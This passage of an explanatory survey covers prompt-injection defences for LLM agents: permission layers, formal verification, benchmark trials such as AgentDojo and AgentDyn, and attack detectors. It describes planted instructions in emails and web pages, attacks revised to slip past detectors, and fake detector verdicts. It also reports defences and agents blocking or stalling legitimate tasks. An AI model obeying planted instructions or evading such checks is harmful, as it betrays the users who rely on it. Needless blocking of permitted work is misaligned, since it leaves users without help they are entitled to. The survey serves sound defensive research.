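For the mail assistant, the stub can obtain approval for a reply to the supplier and then submit it with a different recipient, body or attachment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) suggests further cases, including expired approvals, approvals the agent has already used, and a test component that falsely claims to be a human approver. *Matoi* (2026) describes a change to the tool itself, in which a configuration update adds a data export to a customer-support operation but keeps the operation's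 name. A test that compares only the tool's name and arguments would miss this.

### SLED: trying every request up to a bound

A stub makes only the requests its author thought of. SLED, one of two evaluators Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built for Conflux, instead tries every request a declared model allows. This is a form of model checking, in which a program explores a system's possible states and looks for one that violates a property.

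The tester describes the people, permissions, data, tools and rules in a finite model. At each point where the language model would act, SLED tries every well-formed proposal. It explores the resulting sequences breadth-first until it covers the whole finite model, finds a violation or reaches its bound. If it finds a violation, it reports the actions that led to it.

For example, a model might have an employee, an outsider and one action, sharing a file, which only the employee may perform. SLED tries sharing the file before and after reading the outsider's message. Conflux's rule, which requires everyone who influenced an action to have permission for it, should allow the first sequence and block the second. If the model's code failed to record the outsider's influence, the second sequence would be allowed, and SLED would find and report it.

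In one series of tests, SLED checked five small models completely and found no violation. Each had 30 or 58 states, and the last step could contain up to six actions. Larger models quickly required too much computation. Of 12 generated environments, SLED finished only three at a search depth of three, and none of those three at a depth of four. One unfinished run had already produced 259 million sequences.

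Another test shows why the evaluator must also follow calls that start other agents. Twelve of the test's 20 tasks depended on what a second agent would do. SLED had to treat all 12 as potentially unsafe when it had no description of that agent's behaviour. When it had a description, it found seven safe and five unsafe. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt had planted a bug that made those five unsafe.

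A separate calculation on 351 small examples compared ways of recording who influenced an action. Recording only the person who made the request allowed all 48 vulnerable executions. Recording everyone who might have written the data stopped all 48 but refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Recording the actual contributors stopped all 48 without refusing any legitimate tasks, though that information may be hard to collect in a deployed application.

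### SLED-V: checking a description of the design

SLED-V works on an intermediate representation, a structured description of the system's states and rules that solver programs can analyse. It can classify a design as safe or unsafe, or return "unknown", which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt never count as safe.

A "safe" result can be meaningless if the description makes a violation impossible from the start. SLED-V therefore weakens the rules one at a time and checks whether the property still holds. If it fails, it depended on something the rules enforced. If it holds after every change, the result may only reflect how the tester wrote the description.

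Two solvers and a reference interpreter reached the same verdicts on 11 variants of a design, and the interpreter rejected ten of the variants. This agreement shows that the programs interpret those descriptions consistently. The reference model has one person, one action and one permission that is either on or off, so it doesn't cover groups of people or full access policies. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also have not proved that the running software matches the description.

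### Agenra: rules that run in a verified core

Agenra brings the proof closer to the software. It is a policy language with an enforcement core in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. In its main example, an agent has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The policy has four requirements:

- The message must have a "public" label.
- Its body must come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields.
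- The recipient must match the address returned by a designated directory lookup.
- The user's permissions and a separate application limit must each allow another send.

When the agent proposes the message, Python code passes the call to the Lean core, which checks the stored values against these requirements. The core deducts the send from both limits before the tool runs, and a failed send still counts. The developer can also require approval of the exact call. If the agent then produces an identical summary, the new copy needs its own approval.

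Shivakumar and colleagues are especially concerned with policy changes. Suppose a policy lists two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. The agent can delete A and then B. If the developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, because the core takes the first one that fits. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can then delete A again but not B. A test of individual calls would miss this, because either deletion is still allowed as the first call.

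Agenra can check whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. On 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't mean the new policy is safe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice above one keeps every old sequence but also permits a second message.

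A bounded search that uses the same Lean functions as the running core can look for such violations. With at most five events, it found no violations in the report example, but it also found no way to deliver the report, so Agenra calls the result vacuous. With six events, the search found a delivery and took less than a second. With eight, it took 154 seconds and more than 12 million steps. When the developers raised the send limit to two, the search found the second message.

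### What a proof leaves open in deployed code

A proof covers only the objects its author defined. Suppose the mathematical model of the mail tool has one recipient field, but the real tool also accepts addresses for copies. The proof that every recipient passes the check remains correct for the model, but the application can still copy the price list to the outsider. Conflux's theorem assumes that the software applies the rule as written.

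Agenra's proofs cover functions that actually run, which removes part of this gap. But its Python code still has to translate the policy correctly and run exactly the call that Lean checked, and the developer has to declare what each tool does. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues left out some of a tool's effects, and the core allowed an undeclared deletion. The proofs also assume one call at a time, so parallel calls still need their own tests.

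Millstone and colleagues connect their mathematical model to their code with conformance tests, which the code must pass before they run any benchmark. Some tests use hand-written expected results for complete requests and responses. Others check general properties, such as that adding a restriction never gives the agent more access. The team also breaks the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. However, two of the controls on written data run only in artificial tests, because no configuration the team ships can reach them.

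Passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that the permission layer will handle the next call correctly. As Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue, two programs can behave identically in every test and differ afterwards, so the tests can't distinguish them.

Correct code can also enforce the wrong policy. He and Yu gave their gateway a deliberately permissive policy, and it authorised an undesirable action as designed. The first version of Agenra's report policy had an accidental gap. It required the message to be public but didn't require the text to come from Sanitize, so unrelated public text could go to Alice. No attack in the live trials exploited this, but when Shivakumar and colleagues replayed recorded calls, the policy allowed five that it should have refused. Adding the missing requirement blocks all five. The policy still accepts a stranger's text if the agent passes it through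 Sanitize first, and preventing that takes another rule about what Sanitize may receive.

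## Benchmark trials of permission enforcement

A stub test can confirm that a permission layer blocks what its policy forbids, but it can't measure how much of the employee's work still gets done. That depends on which calls a live model attempts and how it responds when one fails. To measure it, researchers use benchmarks that give an agent ordinary tasks and plant attacks in the data it reads.

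### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and many of the systems already described have results on it. It simulates four environments: a workspace with mail, calendar and files; a travel-booking service; a bank account; and a Slack team whose agent can also read web pages. The 97 user tasks include paying a bill and adding a colleague to a Slack channel. The version used in the FIDES trial also has 36 injection tasks, each a goal for the attacker.

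Testers pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. They plant text with the attacker's goal somewhere the agent will read it, then let the agent run. Its tool calls change the simulated mailbox or bank account. Afterwards, one function checks whether the agent met the user's goal and another checks whether it met the attacker's. The two results are independent, so an agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker.

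### FIDES: attacks stopped

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested a basic planner, a variable-passing planner and FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and averaged the results over five runs. The basic planner reads every tool result directly. The variable-passing planner is FIDES without the quarantined model or the "inspect" tool, so it can't read hidden data. They ran each planner with and without label checks before tool calls. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted a fixed text that it couldn't revise after a failure.

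Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner, 21 against FIDES and none against the variable-passing planner. The attacks on FIDES succeeded because nothing prevented its planner from revealing an untrusted variable and acting on it. With checks, no attack succeeded against any of the three planners. Twenty attacks succeeded against Tool Filter, a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and the application removes the rest. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, therefore worked about as well without checks as removing tools.

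These are manual counts. AgentDojo's own scoring gave 160 successes against the unprotected basic planner and 3 against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected the counted successes and rejected some for three reasons:

- The scoring function for one Slack attack looks only for a call that invites a new user, so it counts the call even if the policy blocked it.
- Some attacks asked for things the policy permits, such as a calendar event with no participants.
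- Some attacks changed only the text of the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit.

Removing the blocked calls corrects an error in the benchmark, but removing the permitted actions and altered answers is a decision about what counts as an attack. A user who books a trip because of a planted recommendation might consider that an attack.

The zero was also close to certain in advance, because the labels came from the suite's own attacks and the researchers had written policies to block harmful calls influenced by the fields those attacks used. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its labels on these tasks, but it doesn't show how the software handles a field that is labelled wrongly.

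### FIDES: tasks lost

The drop in task completion caused by the checks was much harder to predict. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each planner completed with GPT-4o and no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
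| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Variable passing, no checks | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 46.5 |
| Variable passing, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The basic planner's score fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, because once it had read one untrusted field, such as a transaction's subject line, every later transfer failed the check. Its score did not fall in travel, where many tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the planner has read untrusted data, as long as no confidential data leaves.

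Checks lowered FIDES's completion rate less, and it completed 52.5% of banking tasks. Costa and colleagues reviewed its failures by hand and found that most were in tasks the policy was meant to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. Revealing the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the payment fails. GPT-4o caused other failures by confusing variable names and, in one task, by listing all the Slack channels, which have untrusted names, although the user had already named the channel she wanted.

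The two causes can be roughly separated, because Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent reads. Under their policies, a perfect model could complete every task where the sequence doesn't depend on that data, which is 95% of tasks in the workspace, 90% in travel, 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024, FIDES with checks completed 64.5% in the workspace, 68.0% in travel, 56.2% in banking and 54.3% in Slack. So a better model would probably gain little in banking and Slack unless someone relaxed the policy, but it could complete many more tasks in the workspace and travel. The comparison isn't exact, because a few tasks that should have failed succeeded by accident.

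The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic planner, or 16% more with o1. These figures are percentage points, and the basic planner in this comparison runs under the same checks as FIDES. Compared with the basic planner without checks, FIDES with checks scored about 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to add FIDES to an existing assistant.

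The variable-passing planner completed some tasks by luck. It recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings, and it got credit for a bill-payment task even though it couldn't pay the bill, because the correct outcome was to do nothing. With o1 and no checks, the same planner completed only 18% of tasks on average, perhaps because o1 guesses less.

### Progent on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. ASB's tasks are much simpler than AgentDojo's. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count an average of three tools and one step per ASB task in *AgentDyn*, compared with about 20 tools and 3.5 steps per AgentDojo task.

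GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer, and the approver accepted every expansion. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads any outside data. Keeping that policy fixed for the whole task brought the rate down to 2.5%. Updates with automatic approval lowered it to 1.0% and improved utility. Refusing every expansion lowered it a little further, and manual approval brought it to zero. However, the manual test assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any rule that added the attacker's address. This is the best case for human approval, and a busy employee may be much less careful.

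On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools that seemed relevant to the task and had names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told these tools from the legitimate ones without knowing in advance which to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack could succeed.

### Progent in existing agent frameworks

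A benchmark's built-in agent may behave differently from the agents developers deploy. Shi and colleagues therefore moved AgentDojo's tools and tasks to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Other agent software could then attempt the same tasks.

Adding Progent to LangChain and to the OpenAI Agents SDK, a similar library, took a few lines of code. OpenHands, a finished agent product, kept its code unchanged and sent its model and tool traffic through a Progent proxy. Attack success fell to about 1% in all three. The proxy can't block a built-in agent tool whose calls bypass it, so stub tests should also check for this gap.

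The test of one policy shared by seven agents used AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, to run a coordinator and six specialists in areas such as banking and travel. Without Progent, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the group than against a single agent, probably because the specialists are partly isolated from one another. The group also completed slightly fewer tasks. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and utility stayed similar.

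These trials show that Progent works with other people's agent loops. The trials still used AgentDojo's mailboxes and bank accounts, so they add little evidence about how Progent performs on different tasks.

### AgentDyn: when the plan has to change

AgentDojo's tasks suit defences that fix permissions early. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, the agent can predict both tool calls before it starts. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require planning along the way. Costa and colleagues, using a different definition, put about a fifth of the tasks in a similar group. AgentDojo's tool results also contain few harmless instructions, so a defence can ignore all instructions in them and lose very little.

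AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and pairs them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 test cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the user must log in first. The average task takes seven steps across three applications, with 33 tools available. Attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertising banner.

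The attack text was a standard template from AgentDojo, fixed in advance. Each cell below gives the number of tasks completed without an attack, out of 60, followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32; 37.8% | 31; 20.6% | 36; 11.9% |
| Tool Filter | 5; 4.2% | 1; 0% | 1; 0% |
| CaMeL | 0; 0% | 0; 0% | 0; 0% |
| Progent | 4; 1.7% | 15; 1.6% | 8; 0% |
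| DRIFT | 18; 0.8% | 22; 1.1% | 20; 3.1% |

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the number of completed tasks from 32 to 4 out of 60. That drop is too large to be due to chance, even on such a small benchmark. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, since undefended GPT-4o completes about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues blame how the rules were assigned. The policy model often misjudged which tools a task would need when it had more to consider, and these mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked nearly every useful tool. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow permissions, so a mistaken one can take effect unnoticed.

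The other systems over-block for related reasons. Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start, including some that the task needs later. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program, which can't respond to an unexpected login page. DRIFT also plans at the start, but a model then judges whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. This preserved more than half of the completed tasks, but it means relying on a model's judgement during the run. AgentDyn's first author also led the work on DRIFT, so a retest by another group would be useful.

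The trials also had no user for the agents to ask. Agents kept stopping for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without it. A deployed assistant could probably recover some of the lost tasks by asking the employee, if the employee tolerated the interruptions.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their benchmark, AgentPI, which covers five kinds of task where the agent has to act on what it reads. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some defences that control execution refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

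AgentDyn didn't test FIDES. A FIDES planner can reveal data and plan again, so it would probably do better than CaMeL on this benchmark. But many of AgentDyn's tasks require a purchase or another consequential action after the agent has followed a third party's instruction, and a policy like the one in the banking trial would block those actions.

### AutoDojo: how much the user leaves open

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn with a program that rewrites the attacks for each defence. Rewriting raised attack success against several defences, and attack success against Progent reached 7.7% with GPT-4o mini. *AutoDojo* also includes separate results for the original fixed attack, which are comparable with those from the earlier trials.

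On AgentDojo's tasks, Progent and ROPE, which checks where each sensitive argument came from, each reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with GPT-4o mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Shi and colleagues also found only a small reduction in their own trial of Progent, so the collapse in its utility on AgentDyn probably comes from that benchmark's tasks. However, AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments and leaves out the workspace, which is the closest to the mail assistant.

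Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new address to put on her account.
- In a parameter-open task, she gives the action but the details are elsewhere, as when she asks the agent to pay the bill in a file.
- In an action-open task, outside content determines the action, as when she asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

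Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases with GPT-4o mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. The pattern was similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. Progent and DRIFT did so partly because, for many action-open tasks, their policies allowed only tools that read data. This blocks an attacker's payment, but also any payment on the user's own to-do list. AgentDojo has so few action-open tasks that blocking legitimate actions in them barely affects its average, whereas AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks that need replanning.

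The request to sort out Thursday's meeting is close to action-open. The employee has named a goal, but the supplier's email determines whether the assistant should accept a time, propose another or cancel.

### Reading a results table

To judge a permission layer by its attack success rate, the developer of the mail assistant needs to compare it with the rate for the same model with no defence. In AutoDojo, the fixed attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so a defence that did nothing would also have scored 0.3%. The same attack text has been public since 2024, and Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably trained on it. They put older models in their main table for that reason, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

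The choice of model also affects how much a defence appears to contribute. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it, a drop of about six points, compared with nearly 39 points for GPT-4o. Both results are consistent with an effective permission layer, but with Claude Sonnet 4 there were fewer successful attacks for it to stop. Utility also depends on the model. On AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B completed only 6 of the 60 tasks without a defence, so adding one could not lower its score by much.

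Next, the developer should find out who wrote the rules. Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each of 27 tools by hand. They also tuned the planner's instructions on the workspace tasks, so the workspace scores may be somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues let a model write Progent's task rules, but on AgentDojo they first allowed the harmless read-only tools by hand. Anyone who adopts either system has to do the equivalent work for their own tools, and may do it less well than the system's designers did.

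The definition of a successful attack can differ between two trials of the same benchmark. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel data could simply falsify it. Like Costa and colleagues before them, they also corrected a Slack attack whose scoring counted blocked calls as successes. Both changes are defensible, but they mean Progent's 1.0% and FIDES's zero aren't scores on the same test.

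An attack success rate should be read alongside the utility figure. In AgentDyn, CaMeL has a perfect security score but completes no tasks. The average may also hide how a defense performs on the tasks that matter to her. She could take a few weeks of real requests to the mail assistant, sort them into AutoDojo's three groups, and run the permission layer on each group separately. If most of the requests resemble the one about Thursday's meeting, AgentDyn's results will be a better guide than AgentDojo's.

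## Measurements of prompt-attack detectors

For open-ended requests like the one about Thursday's meeting, a permission layer strict enough to stop most attacks also blocks much of the work the employee asked for. A detector restricts nothing in advance, so how much it hinders the employee depends on how often it mistakes harmless mail for an attack.

### How detectors decide

The simplest detectors search for known phrases. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the phrase rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detection library, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect ones, which don't use such wording.

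A text classifier learns from examples labelled as attacks or harmless text, then scores each new text. The application flags any text that scores above a threshold. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on web pages. It splits each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the score for the whole page. The length of the page therefore doesn't lower the score of a short attack, but a longer page has more windows that could cause a false alarm.

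A second LLM can act as a judge. The application gives it the text and a written policy on what counts as an attack, and the LLM returns a verdict with a short explanation. This needs no training, but large general models cost much more to run than a small classifier, and text planted by an attacker can influence the verdict.

A known-answer test checks whether a model still performs a simple task after reading incoming text. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, gives a specially trained model a request to output a secret key, followed by the incoming text. If the model doesn't return the key, something in the text has probably diverted it, though a harmless instruction can also do this.

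Other detectors use a model's internal signals. One compares the model's activations (its internal numerical values) for the user's prompt with and without a tool result, and a classifier decides whether the difference is abnormal. AttentionTracker uses attention, the weights that set how much the model draws on each earlier token. It finds the parts of the model whose attention tends to shift from the original instruction to a planted one, and flags a text when those parts give too little attention to the original. These methods need access to a model's internals, which developers who use a commercial model usually don't have. They could run the text through a separate open model, but it might not react as the application's model does.

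### Where a detector can sit

| Position | What the detector checks in the mail assistant | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request, including pasted text | Anything that arrives later |
| Tool result | Each incoming email, in its original wording | False information that contains no instruction |
| Between calls | The reader's summary | A planted request that now looks like ordinary business |
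| Proposed action | The writer's tool call, compared with the employee's request | A suitable call with false details |
| Final output | The answer the employee is about to see | Actions that have already run |

A detector's published scores apply only to the kind of text its developers tested it on. BrowseSafe-Guard's scores measure how well it detects attacks in web pages, so they give little indication of how well it would detect them in summaries that one model call writes for another.

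Detection needs its own call instead of being left to the writer's model, because Chen and colleagues found that models are unreliable at checking for attacks while they work. They ran 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same attacked pages. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page in its separate detection run.

That call doesn't have to slow the assistant down. The detector in *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took about 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per step on a single GPU, while the web agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds to choose an action. The application can run the detector and the agent at the same time, provided it holds the action until the detector returns its verdict.

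### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector's false-positive rate describes only its errors on harmless inputs. Its true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, and it also depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

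where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

Suppose an application handles 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 contain attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 0.9%, so a reviewer would open about 112 flagged inputs for each attack found. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about 1,000 and raises precision to 8%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. Catching every attack would help much less, because it would add only ten true alarms.

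Extra checks add false alarms. If a harmless run goes through five independent checks that each have a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Checks that look at similar text often make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of a false alarm but also reduces how many more attacks the extra checks can catch.

Cao and colleagues measured how false alarms affect whole tasks, using 802 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that they assumed to be free of attacks. With a GPT-4o agent, the smaller version of WARD flagged 0.26% of 7,605 steps. If these false alarms were independent, they would affect about 2.4% of tasks, but the agent completed only three fewer tasks than it did without the detector. The false alarms must have been clustered or have affected tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. An earlier detector, WebAgentGuard-8b,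 flagged 13% of steps, and the agent completed about 63 fewer tasks with it than without a detector.

Most published scores don't reflect this problem because about half the inputs in the test are attacks. One common score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has an F1 of 91.6% on the HTML pages in Chen and colleagues' test, but it flags 14.3% of the harmless ones. If only one page in 10,000 contained an attack, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms would be correct.

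In the same paper, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or simple phrase rules had flagged. After they removed duplicates, 5.3% of the pages contained an attack, by the votes of three frontier models. This is roughly the combined precision of the two filters. The share of attacks among all the pages the agent read is presumably much lower.

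### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Harmless text can resemble an attack. A supplier might write "please ignore my last email, we're meeting on Thursday", and a help page is full of commands to its readers. NotInject, a test set for this problem, has 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Munirathinam used it to test a detector that adapts a method for comparing DNA sequences, so that it can match known attacks even when someone has swapped in synonyms or added words. The detector caused no extra false alarms on 56 harmless prompts from another test set, but on NotInject it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 (from 0.9% to 3.8% of prompts).

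The earlier result of no false alarms on 56 prompts was weak evidence, because a detector with a 3.8% false-positive rate would produce it about 11% of the time. Munirathinam also warns against relying on false-positive rates measured on test data that matches the training data. For example, one classifier's reported 0.5% comes from 465 records drawn from the same collection as its training set.

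*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) argues that detectors flag harmless text because they treat every instruction as an attack. For example, a grammar tool's output might include an instruction to use the active voice, which helps a writing assistant do its task. The paper's detector therefore sorts incoming text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with one that fits it, and text with no relevant instruction. It checks tool results against the user's request and user messages against the system prompt.

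The comparison uses attention. For token i of the incoming text x and token j of the trusted instruction s, a model with L layers and H attention heads per layer provides a list zᵢⱼ of L × H attention values. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these lists over all pairs of tokens,

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

and a small neural network converts the average into a probability for each class. The stronger version passes each list through part of the network before averaging, so that an unusual pattern in a few tokens is less likely to disappear in the average.

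GPT-4o wrote the test data for ten agents in each of eight areas, such as coding, shopping and messaging. For each area, Jia and colleagues trained a detector on eight agents and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, both versions of the detector had false-positive and miss rates of at most 1% in every area. The paper also gives slightly higher averages for the same model, up to 2% and 4%, without explaining the difference. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, missed at least 70% of the indirect attacks in every area, and DataSentinel flagged up to 48% of the harmless tool results.

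Jia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on the same data as AlignSentinel, which makes it a fairer comparison than the ready-made detectors. It flagged at most 3% of harmless tool results. It missed no indirect attacks in five of the eight areas, but missed 17% in two others. Training on data that matches the test data probably explains much of AlignSentinel's lead over the ready-made detectors.

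The stronger version also did well on other benchmarks. On one test of conflicting instructions, it made no errors on tool results but missed 4% to 10% of the conflicts in user messages, depending on the model. However, an instruction can fit the task but come from someone without the authority to give it, and the text alone doesn't show this. A request for the price list, for example, looks the same whether a customer or an outsider wrote it.

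### Detection on web pages

WARD, published in May 2026, checks a page's HTML text, a screenshot and the user's task together. Cao and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on about 177,000 samples from 709 web addresses and ten simulated platforms. In each sample, a generator inserted either an attack or a harmless message into a pop-up, banner, comment or similar element, so the detector couldn't learn to flag every pop-up.

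The main test has 1,500 attacked and 1,500 harmless samples from sites not used in training. The smaller WARD model caught 99.6% of the attacks, and its precision implies that it flagged 14 harmless samples, or 0.9%. The best of the 25 baselines, Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, classified 96.4% of all samples correctly, compared with 99.3% for this WARD model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4% of attacks but flagged about 17% of harmless samples. WARD had an advantage in this test because the same process generated the training and test attacks.

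WARD also caught every attack in four outside benchmarks. Three of these contain no harmless pages, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well on them. The fourth has 2,682 harmless samples, and the smaller model flagged only one of them.

BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, uses mostly real attacks. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an attack. In 32,187 pairs, the attack comes from a live website that the browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page comes in four views: HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the structured outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues held back 9,175 pairs for testing. The table gives results for some of the detectors, in percent.

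| Detector | F1, HTML | False positives, HTML | False positives, Markdown | False positives, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3 | 21.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

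BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. However, it was trained on other pairs from the same benchmark, whereas the frontier models were given a single published prompt.

That prompt may account for many of their false alarms. Chen and colleagues kept a harmless page in the benchmark only if Claude Sonnet 5 judged it harmless in every view. With the detection prompt, the same model then flagged a fifth to a quarter or more of those pages. A team that uses an LLM as a judge should therefore test its policy wording as carefully as its choice of model.

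The view affects which attacks a detector finds, even when every view contains the full attack. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. Counting any alarm would also combine the false alarms from all three views, but the paper doesn't give the combined false-alarm rate. Some models did worse on screenshots, with GPT-5.4 nano's F1 falling from 78.4% on its best text view to 37.5%.

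Chen and colleagues record the languages of each page and attack but don't report detection rates by language. In 24.4% of pairs, the attack and the page share no language, usually because the attack is in English and the page is in another language. The test set has thousands of English attacks but only 17 in Japanese and four in Hindi, so a company whose mail is mostly in Japanese would need its own test.

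The benchmark also leaves out attacks that its selection process missed. It includes a page only if the classifier or the phrase rules flagged it and the three frontier models then mostly agreed that it contained an attack. Recall on all live attacks may therefore be lower than the benchmark scores.

The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of pages. Its false-positive rate on HTML is 6.5% if refusals are excluded and 23.6% if each one counts as an alarm. An application that uses such a model as a judge needs a rule for pages the model refuses to classify.

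### Attacks revised to get past the detector

All four papers also tested attackers who could revise their text. For AlignSentinel, Jia and colleagues used information from inside the model to adjust the attack's tokens, both to make the model give the attacker's answer and to lower the detector's estimate that the text was an attack. After 50 steps per sample, the detector missed 5% to 8% of attacks, depending on the model, up from zero. However, the attacks' success rate against the undefended model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%.

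Jia and colleagues see a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the model. But their search was short and ended with weaker attacks than it started with, so a longer or better search might find stronger ones. The detector's starting error rates also match those of the simpler version of AlignSentinel, which leaves the stronger version untested.

In the test of WARD, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the attacks, using the detector's reasoning and a record of earlier failures. With ten attempts per sample, it got past the smaller WARD model on 5.6% of samples and the larger one on 3.1%. Before Cao and colleagues trained the models against this kind of attacker, the figures were 28.8% and 21.9%. The test used new websites but the same attack program as the training.

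In a second test, a different attack program used GPT-5.1 to rewrite attacks on ordinary text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. About 3% of attacks succeeded with WARD, compared with 46% to 92% with three other detectors. Cao and colleagues don't report how much harmless text WARD flagged on these tasks, so over-flagging could explain part of the result.

Cao and colleagues also planted false verdicts in the detector's own output format. WARD still caught all of these attacks, but versions not trained on such tricks did much worse, with recall as low as 17% in one test. One attack that did get past WARD was an invented list of ten bicycles matching the user's request, placed in the search box of a classified-ads site. They note that a detector strict enough to catch this would also flag many genuine recommendations.

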